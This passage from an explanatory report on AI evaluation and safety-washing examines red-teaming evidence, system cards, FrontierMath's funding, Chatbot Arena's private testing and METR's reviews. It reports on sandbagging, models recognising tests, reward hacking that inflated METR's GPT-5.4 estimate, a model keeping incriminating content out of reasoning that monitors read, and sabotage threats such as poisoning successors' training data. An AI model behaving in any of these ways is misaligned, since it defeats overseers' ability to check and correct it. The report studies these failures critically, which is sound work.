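Skilled red-teaming can provide evidence much faster than a fixed list of requests. Suppose a team would break the safeguards of 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break H-3, that result is nine times as likely if H-3 is acceptable than if it is dangerous. But if the team would also break 90% of acceptable models, its failure would provide no evidence about whether H-3 is dangerous. To estimate how often they would break dangerous models, evaluators need to try their methods on a model they know to be dangerous, much as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggested for tests of agents. Kaur says companies often build such models but almost never report the results.

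Barnett and Thiergart's claim largely holds up. Kaur accepts that a test that finds no harmful output is almost no evidence that every method of eliciting one would fail. If H-3 refused 500 requests, that can support the conclusion that it rarely helps with similar requests, but not that nobody can get it to help.

### Evaluation awareness and verdicts on alignment

Any of these calculations can fail if the model recognises the test. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, may behave better during a test. It may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Awareness makes good behaviour weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the model has changed its behaviour. Running more tests may not help much because, as Kaur points out, a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test no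 longer gives independent answers. A thousand good answers are then weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones would be.

This is a particular problem for claims about alignment, which concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Evaluators sometimes use honeypots, tests that give a model an apparent chance to cause harm unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart note that a honeypot can catch a misaligned model but can't provide robust evidence that a model is aligned, because a sophisticated misaligned model might detect the test.

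Developers tend to express their confidence about alignment in words. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". This claim covers only harm caused mainly by the model itself, not misuse by people. According to thezvi, Anthropic rated alignment risk for the later Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model.

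Anthropic acknowledged that some risk exists and that it has grown, which gave readers a more accurate impression than an unqualified "safe" would have. But "very low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and an official might want very different precautions in the two cases. The phrase also doesn't show how bad a result would have had to be for Anthropic to change "very low" to "low". Precise probabilities might be worse if nobody has the evidence to support them, but Anthropic could still describe the findings that would have changed its verdict, as STREAM asks in chemistry and biology.

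A safety verdict on one model may also depend on a verdict about another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, that it had already judged Fable 5's alignment risk very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. A reader therefore has to check the case for Fable 5 as well as the comparison. The comparison is more useful for capabilities than for alignment, since a less capable model can have worse tendencies. The argument about alignment therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's statement that it found no new concerning properties, which is weaker evidence if Opus 5 recognised that it was being tested.

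### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluators state which of three kinds of claim they are making, because each kind needs a different test.

- A capability claim is about what a model can do. Evaluators should use the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user could reasonably have.
- A safeguard claim is about whether protections withstand attack. Evaluators should use the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary they have in mind.
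- A comparison claim is about which of several models does better. Evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, even if this prevents some models from doing their best.

A result that supports one kind of claim may not support another. If Halden gives H-2 and H-3 the same simple tools and H-3 resists more attacks, Halden can say that H-3 is more robust than H-2, but not that H-3's safeguards would stop an expert. Results also depend on how much text a model can process during the test. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised that limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe such a score as a lower bound.

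The playbook also lists five problems that evaluators should look for before they trust a score. They don't all distort it in the same direction:

| Problem | What happens | Usual effect on a test of dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model gets credit through a shortcut | Exaggerates the danger |
| Contamination | The model has seen the answers or can look them up | Exaggerates the danger |
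| Refusals | The model declines tasks it could do | Hides the danger |
| Broken problems | Missing files or unfair scoring make success impossible | Hides the danger |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately does badly | Hides the danger |

METR tested GPT-5.4 by estimating the length of task, in human working time, that it could complete with a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks through reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

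Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by telling it that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these trials, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control trials. Its good behaviour is therefore only partly reassuring, and Apollo's result is more useful because readers can see both findings.

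OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. But most of the advice in its playbook would make its models look more dangerous, because stronger elicitation reveals more ability. A more important limitation is that the playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment.

### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

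OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the model's cyber capabilities are dangerous, because they meet the threshold OpenAI had published for Critical capability. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra met the threshold. By the release on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra did. Barnett and Thiergart's objection doesn't apply here, because successful attacks are enough to show that a model has an ability.

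The case for releasing Astra therefore depends on its safeguards and its behaviour. As evidence for both, the card's safety overview relies mostly on comparisons with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's resistance to one kind of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document try to take over an agent, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut successful attacks by a factor of about 18. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The overview doesn't give a minimum level of resistance required for release, so readers can't use it to judge whether Astra's improvement over Sol is enough.

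OpenAI reports details that help readers interpret its jailbreak results. It tested Astra without the safeguards that protect the public version, so the whole product should be harder to attack. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks. OpenAI also says it designed the prompts to defeat earlier models and therefore expected those models to do worse. Astra's lead over them in these tests probably exaggerates the difference users would see.

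The evidence on alignment is harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the flags came from monitors that read this reasoning, Astra may have received fewer partly because the monitors missed some of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. Astra may well be better aligned, but the drop in flags doesn't prove that it misbehaves half as often.

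OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability prominently, in the same overview as its good news. On 9 September, it expanded the card's discussion of limitations and added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It recorded the change in a public log, so later readers can find it. Customers who had relied on the card during the first six days would have had to check again to learn of the change.

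## Judging the host of a benchmark: purpose, funding and control

When OpenAI published its conclusions about Astra in its own system card, readers knew they were relying on OpenAI. Readers can have more confidence in a score on the website of a charity or research institute, especially one known for its work on AI safety. That trust can cause problems even when the benchmark doesn't test safety, as when a safety charity lists H-2's mathematics score.

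### How a mathematics score could make a developer look safe

If an organisation has "safety" in its name, visitors to its website may assume that it tests for safety or approves of the companies it lists. Wischnewski and colleagues' findings on seals suggest that this effect would be strongest among people who already trust the host.

A host or developer can also describe ordinary testing as responsible behaviour. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, as saying that "we cannot deploy AI responsibly" without knowing how it delivers value to humans. He is right that a company should know whether its product is useful. But Chatbot Arena's visitors vote for the answer they prefer, so a developer that repeated his remark beside its ranking could give the impression that a popular model is safe.

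Readers may also assume that a model scrutinized in one area has been scrutinized in every area. If Halden lets an institute test H-2 on secret mathematics problems under strict conditions, the company looks as though it has nothing to hide, even though it may have refused everyone who asked to test H-2 for help with biological weapons.

On the other hand, a high mathematics score mainly shows that a model is powerful, which many people find alarming. Someone worried about AI might trust Halden less after learning that H-2 can solve problems that take experts days. Alarm isn't always bad for a developer, though. Leicht warns in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluation results can come to look like part of AI companies' carefully managed effort to draw publicity from worries about safety. A reader could also be both impressed by H-2's power and reassured about Halden.

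Nobody can tell which effect is stronger from a score alone, so a critic still needs evidence that readers draw conclusions about safety from the score. The host's name and the developer's advertising can provide some of that evidence.

### Seven questions for a host

1. What does the host say the benchmark is for? "A test of advanced mathematics" gives readers little reason to think about safety. "Part of our work to make AI safe" does, and the host should then explain the connection.
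2. Who paid to build the benchmark, and who pays for each run? A developer that pays for both has more influence than one that buys a single test.
3. Who owns the tasks? The owner may be able to keep them from competitors, or from researchers who want to look for mistakes.
4. Who can see the tasks and answers, and when? A developer that has them can train on them, or use them to choose between experimental versions of a model.
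5. Who can stop or delay publication? This applies to the name of the funder as well as to bad scores.
6. What is the host known for? A safety charity has to be more careful than a mathematics department, because visitors are more likely to read a safety claim into whatever it publishes.
7. How does the developer use the result? Halden might quote the score in a table of mathematics results, or under the headline "Independent experts test H-2".

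The last two questions matter most for safety-washing, while the middle four mainly show whether the score is trustworthy.

A host with good intentions can still lend developers unearned credibility, and those intentions can even make the problem worse. A host with a long record of honest work has more credibility to lend, and its staff may be slower to notice that a contract looks bad to outsiders.

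### FrontierMath from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. According to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a forum post, about a quarter of the problems were at the level of an international school olympiad, and another quarter would take an expert weeks to solve. Epoch paid independent mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 to contribute. It kept the problems secret so that models couldn't learn the answers in training.

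When Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November, it didn't mention that OpenAI had commissioned the work. It set out the terms two months later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

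OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to them.

In January 2025, a contractor complained on LessWrong that Epoch hadn't been open with contributors about OpenAI's funding. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly hadn't known that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). But another contributor wrote under the forum post that an industry sponsor had been obvious from the start to anyone reading between the lines, and that OpenAI was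 the natural guess. This mathematician had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that he said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. But Epoch later acknowledged that the contract would have let it tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it had failed to do so systematically.

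Besiroglu also said that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had downloaded the problems long after fixing o3's training data, and had looked at the results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. If so, FrontierMath couldn't have helped OpenAI build that version of o3, but outsiders had no way to check this.

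#### The holdout set and Epoch's own test

Besiroglu referred to a holdout set that OpenAI hadn't seen and that would let Epoch verify scores independently. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that Epoch was still developing the set. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test. Epoch then announced that the set would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions.

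The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was not a holdout at all, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

Romer's first point was good, but his prediction was wrong. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and reported a score of about 10%. The test used 290 problems, most of which OpenAI could see, rather than the holdout set alone. Still, Epoch published a result that embarrassed the company that had paid for the benchmark.

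The gap between 25% and 10% doesn't prove that OpenAI lied. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that OpenAI had said in December that the higher figure came from letting o3 use a lot of computing power on each problem, and that it described the released version as tuned for speed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, and that OpenAI tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems. But people who tried the public model with the 25% in mind would have expected too much of it.

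Epoch made a stronger holdout for Tier 4, a later set of very hard problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. This answers Romer's objection. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, five of them from the held-out 20. That is 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI had. The numbers are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but the results give no sign that access inflated the score.

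#### Ownership and access in late 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI's page for the current version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, stated that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to a subset of it. In November 2024, Epoch had not told readers either fact. The page also records that in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. Keeping problems secret protects a benchmark from cheating, but it also means fewer people can find mistakes.

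In July 2026, Epoch AI launched a separate benchmark of unsolved problems, which it developed independently and owns alone. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* explains that anyone may buy access to the programs that check the answers. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer, so it was still paying Epoch, but on terms also available to its competitors.

Epoch has taken money from another developer and still published a poor result. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and reported that the model scored 2% on Tier 4.

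### Whether FrontierMath was safety-washing

The FrontierMath affair involved a serious conflict of interest, but there is little evidence that it was safety-washing. OpenAI presented o3's score as a sign of mathematical ability. The scientist Gary Marcus, one of the harshest critics, told Fortune that OpenAI had designed the presentation to make o3 look "closer to AGI" than it was. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most mental work. The exaggeration Marcus alleged would be unlikely to make o3 look safer.

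The best argument for calling it safety-washing concerns the contributors. Some people in the forum discussions thought mathematicians had joined because they expected a test from Epoch to help the world prepare for dangerous AI. One commenter asked why anybody regarded FrontierMath as a safety project, and another answered that Epoch had described it only as a test of AI's limits. If contributors were mistaken, it was probably about who would benefit from their work. Not telling them was a material omission, since some might have refused to take part, but being mistaken about who would benefit is different from believing that o3 was safe.

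The conflict of interest existed whether or not OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI was competing on a test that it had paid for, owned and could study in private. Readers in November 2024 didn't know this. Disclosure would have let them decide how far to discount OpenAI's score.

FrontierMath may also have helped OpenAI build more capable models. A developer can run a hard test on many experimental versions and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the answers. OpenAI wouldn't have had this help if Epoch had only tested finished models. A sceptic replied under the forum post that OpenAI could easily have hired mathematicians itself. One rough estimate put the cost of making the benchmark at $400,000 to $2 million, a small sum for OpenAI. But some of the mathematicians might have refused to work for OpenAI, or charged it more. Epoch's good name may have given OpenAI cheaper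 labour and a test that looked more independent, even if it did nothing for OpenAI's reputation for safety.

A different use of the score could change this verdict. Even with the same contract, problems and 25% score, the charge of safety-washing would be strong if OpenAI had told customers that a respected institute tests its models and listed FrontierMath as an example of its commitment to safety.

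### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge in many subjects, and its connection with safety lies in the name of one of its makers, the Center for AI Safety. Most of the researchers who had criticised safetywashing in 2024 worked there. The Center built the benchmark with Scale AI, which sells data and tools for developing and testing AI. According to Scale AI, the two organisations collected more than 70,000 trial questions and reduced them to 3,000. They offered $500,000 in prizes. In the first results, published in early 2025, leading models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

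The exam does well on several of the questions for hosts. Its makers described it as a test of knowledge and reasoning, not safety. They promised to open most of the exam questions to researchers generally and hold back a small subset to detect cheating. That arrangement is much fairer to competing developers than FrontierMath's was. They also paid people to report serious errors and required them to keep those errors confidential. This protected the questions but let the hosts decide when everyone else learned of a problem, though they promised to publish a list of the reported errors.

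The exam helped with capabilities despite good disclosure, and Scale AI advertised this. Its director of research, Summer Yue, said that the exam "provides a roadmap for future research and development". The Center's mission is to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and it could reasonably argue that officials need to know how capable models are becoming, but developers can use the same information to make models more capable.

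The exam is most likely to mislead people about safety through the words developers use to describe it. Suppose Halden announces that H-3 has "the top score on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety". Even if that were true, many readers would think H-3 had passed a safety test. "The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge" would avoid this misunderstanding. The Center can't control every advertisement, but it could ask developers to use the second wording and object publicly when they don't.

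### Chatbot Arena and private testing

Chatbot Arena's scores come from the public's votes, but the host decides which models appear, how often voters see them and which results it publishes. Public voting alone may therefore not prevent a developer from influencing the ranking. Chatbot Arena also isn't a safety test, and Ren and colleagues found that its scores largely tracked capability.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of the site's contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there in a single month, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they rejected. Google and Amazon also tested many versions, but the researchers found no private tests by academic groups.

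A developer that tests several copies of a model privately and publishes only the best score can appear to have a better model through luck alone. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above the model's true level on average.

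In *Our response*, Arena replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits noise when it picks the best of many results. Arena's better reply was that voters keep judging a model after its release, which gradually removes the effect of luck. If a model's public score combined equal numbers of old and new votes, the expected 21-point advantage would fall to about 10 points. Arena's own estimate of the advantage was 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

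Arena also rejected a claim that private testing could add 100 points, because the figure came from a simulation based on the researchers' own assumptions. The paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The real effect is probably smaller than either, unless the versions differ in quality. If they do, a developer gains by finding the one that voters like best. Arena regards this selection as a service to everybody, but Singh and colleagues worry that developers will learn to please Arena's voters without making their models better in general.

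The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy for favoured companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where many of the researchers worked, and fewer for either OpenAI or xAI. The researchers disclosed that Cohere competes on the leaderboard and that they began the study after noticing that voters rarely saw one of its models.

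Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had privately tested more than ten versions at once. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit of perhaps three versions and permanent publication of every score. The software blogger Simon Willison thought Arena's initial response had missed the most interesting point, which was that hiding rejected scores encourages developers to game the ranking and deprives the public of information about how well those developers are doing. He was right about the missing information, because readers would interpret one high score differently if they saw it beside 26 lower ones.

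LMArena now also sells its services to companies that it ranks. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. This gives LMArena a reason to keep large developers happy, though it doesn't show that any ranking is biased. Readers should treat the ranking as evidence of what voters like, and ask how many versions a developer tried. The ranking would contribute to safety-washing only if LMArena or a developer presented it as evidence of safety.

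### Independent runs of the benchmarks cited at launch

In May 2026, the researcher who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, proposed that independent bodies run every benchmark that developers cite when they launch a model. Developers had been comparing scores they had produced in different ways. OpenAI used 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. Anthropic also averaged its results over five attempts for some models and 25 for another.

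These choices can change a score by a few points, and two companies could easily argue over a smaller lead than that. A model that solves 80% of the 477 tasks could score anywhere from about 76% to 81% on the full 500, depending on how it does on the missing 23.

Under the proposal, a developer would give the independent body access to a nearly final model at least a week before launch. The body would use the same method for every company and commit to publishing the results at launch. If a developer wanted its model tested with its own software tools, the body would report that score next to the standard one. Developers could no longer drop a disappointing result after seeing it, but they would still choose which benchmarks to request, so Halden could ask for mathematics and coding and leave out fraud.

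This would take considerable time and money. A week is a long time in a race to release models, and the body would need staff, computing power and enough security to protect unreleased models and secret test questions. It would also have to check that the model it tested was essentially the one the public received, a difficulty acknowledged in the proposal. The proposal includes no budget. As a very rough guide, one commenter in the FrontierMath discussion put OpenAI's bill for running o3 on a single demanding benchmark at around $400,000, or two to three researchers' salaries at Epoch.

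Few charities could pay such bills for every launch, so much of the money would probably come from the developers. The proposal therefore recommends nonprofit bodies that have several funders, depend on no single one, and give the companies no board seats. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because a body with five equal funders could still lose a fifth of its income by offending one. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* considers other arrangements for writing tests, including development by governments and grant-funded third parties. Public money would make an independent body rely less on developers but expose it more to politics.

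Developers may also have little reason to join, because a company with flattering figures benefits from choosing its own method. According to the proposal, the first company to accept independent tests could advertise its openness and draw attention to its rivals' refusal. The proposal cites Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Manufacturers attacked the programme at first, but later took part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Large customers could get developers to join sooner by refusing to buy models that have not been independently tested.

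Unlike a crash test, most of the benchmarks that developers cite at launch don't measure safety. Having an independent body run the mathematics and coding benchmarks would make the scores more accurate and easier to compare, but it would also associate them with a more trusted name. Unless the body stated beside each score what the test did and didn't cover, Halden could display the body's logo above a page of capability results, and customers might mistake the page for a safety certificate.

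## Judging what an outside evaluator's name adds

A logo shows only that its owner let a developer display it. An outside evaluator's name can lend a developer much more credibility, because readers may assume that the evaluator would have reported any serious problem it found. That assumption is safe only if the evaluator had enough access to find such a problem and was free to report it. METR had neither enough access nor that freedom when it first tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023.

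### The GPT-4 and Claude pilots

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to METR, then a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), to help assess whether the model might seek power. The AI Incident Database quotes OpenAI as saying that ARC tested "the ability for the model to autonomously replicate and acquire resources". A model that could copy itself to new computers and get the money to pay for them would be hard to shut down. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reported that a preliminary assessment had found GPT-4 ineffective at this.

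*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) later described this kind of test in more detail. The researchers connected language models to software tools and gave the resulting agents 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

ARC had several early versions of GPT-4 but couldn't fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in its card. It added that the final version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. ARC would have to test and fine-tune the final version before anyone could make a "reliable judgment" about it.

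Anthropic also gave the team early access to Claude. The team tested both companies' models under non-disclosure agreements. METR later explained that it had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody formally expected its findings to affect the companies' release decisions. It could only ask afterwards for permission to publish related research.

A simple calculation shows how much these limits matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Halden's model H-3 has a serious hidden fault. An outside evaluator tests it, and she hears no warning. How far her estimate should fall depends on how likely she was to hear one if the fault existed (assuming that the evaluator never raises false alarms):

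| Chance that the evaluator would find the fault | Chance that it could publish the finding | Reader's probability of a fault after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 15% |
| 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 20% | 19% |

With these invented numbers, an evaluator with excellent access who usually can't publish bad news is slightly less useful to the reader than one with poor access who can always publish it. An evaluator with poor access who usually can't publish bad news is almost useless to her. A confidential test may still make H-3 safer if Halden fixes the problems the evaluator finds, but then the reader is relying on Halden to fix them.

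### How the pilots came to look like oversight

By May 2024, many people working on AI safety believed that METR had ongoing relationships with the leading companies and saw their models before release. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* called this incorrect, saying that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. The claim about access may have been slightly too strong, because METR's website said that companies had also given it some non-public access and computing credits for research.

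METR published a clarification that year asking people not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that had not provided meaningful oversight. In episode *34* of AXRP (2024), an AI safety podcast, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she was puzzled by how much confusion there had been. METR had told Time magazine that its work was research and not auditing, and the GPT-4 card included several statements that ARC lacked the access for a proper evaluation.

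The misunderstanding probably had several causes. OpenAI's caveats were in a long technical document, whereas anyone could repeat that ARC had tested GPT-4. METR, then called ARC Evals, may also have encouraged people to expect too much. When it released its first public report, it wrote that it developed tests to give early warnings of dangerous models and had "public partnerships" with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their systems. A partnership sounds ongoing, and people may expect to hear an early warning themselves. Because of the confidentiality agreements, outsiders also couldn't tell whether METR was quiet because it had found nothing, couldn't speak, or wasn't testing anything.

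METR's policy work may have added to the impression. It had helped develop responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stop scaling up its models under certain conditions unless it has adequate protections. Barnes told AXRP that the idea of centring the policies on these conditions came mostly from her team, and that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. People who knew METR had helped design the policies could easily assume it also checked whether companies followed them.

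In an online discussion with an Anthropic employee in October 2024, METR added that it had written the clarification because it didn't want to "accidentally safety-wash". It wanted to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would tell the public about anything really concerning. It said that a shortage of staff limited its testing, but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle.

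People who believed in this oversight had a false sense of security. But it is hard to accuse anyone of safety-washing over the pilots, because OpenAI accurately described the limits of ARC's test, even if few people read that far, and METR publicly corrected the mistake once it understood how widespread it was. A developer that cited the 2023 tests today as evidence of independent oversight would not have that defence.

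### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report

By 2025, METR had much better access to at least one company's evidence. Anthropic had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. The report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or corrupting safety research. Both models were already in public use, so METR's opinion couldn't have stopped their release.

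According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR's staff the unredacted report, a draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and internal evidence about Opus 4's ability to act autonomously. It also let them ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4. METR started work on 20 August and assessed the last version of the report on 26 October.

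METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. The exchange that followed is the clearest evidence that the review was more than a formality. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model trained under such pressure may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

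METR agreed that the risk was low. It still had nine minor disagreements with the final report and three that it called significant, down from 17 and six in an earlier draft of its review. The three significant ones were:

- Opus 4 might be able to hide misaligned goals without ever writing them down, so the absence of suspicious reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.
- The model might recognise alignment tests without showing it.
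- Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged how complex some kinds of sabotage would be. Corrupting safety research might be within a current model's reach if the company took no precautions.

METR thought that none of these changed the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. That reason won't hold for much more capable models. Anyone who cites the review in support of a later Claude model therefore needs a new argument, or a new review such as the one METR published for Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

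Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which covered technical matters such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered training data. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR judged that the risk of misuse or commercial interests justified them. Only two affected METR's own assessment: an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR could use this information, but readers can't see it and have to trust METR's judgement.

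METR disclosed the review's weaknesses. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power or publish the company's answers about its assumptions. To check those answers, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. This employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one volunteer is a very small sample, and employees with serious complaints might be the least likely to come forward.

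Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication. It made no changes, and METR said both sides understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. But this understanding was informal. METR's name deserves more weight here than in 2023, but less than if the contract had guaranteed METR's right to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

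### What an audit card would tell a reader

METR's disclosures are unusual. To make them routine, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report include certain background information, either in a separate document or as part of a system card. They drew up their list from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten experts. Evaluators would justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations throughout, and would answer six questions:

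- Who are the evaluators, and what expertise and background do they have?
- What did they evaluate, for what purpose, and what would make the result out of date?
- How did they test it, and how should readers interpret the scores?
- What access, computing power, time and money did they have?
- How did the developer choose them, who paid them, and what conflicts of interest do they have?
- Did anyone independent check the work, and how can readers report mistakes?

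Judged by these questions, METR's review is very informative about access and the terms of publication. It also gives some indication of when its conclusion would stop applying, since METR assesses which other models Anthropic's argument covers. But METR doesn't say in the review why Anthropic chose it or whether anyone paid for the work.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each report 0 to 2 points for how thoroughly it covered each subject. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 1.15 for how they tested it, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero on that last subject. The three reports that scored a point on it were by developers, and mostly described arrangements for the human participants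 they compared their models with. None of the 20 reports specified what would make its results obsolete.

These scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were, and a three-point scale is crude. But the missing information is what a reader would use to decide how much weight to give an evaluator's name. Some of the experts said people currently judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their earlier work. They also said policymakers have little time and tend to read the reports only at a high level. An official who does this may remember that METR was involved but not what it was able to check.

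An audit card would correct some of these mistakes, but it takes time to write, relies on the evaluator's honesty, and can't improve a limited test. If ARC had filled one in for GPT-4, readers would have seen the lack of fine-tuning and the confidentiality terms on one page, but they should still have concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could vouch for the released model.

### The argument that evaluators help developers

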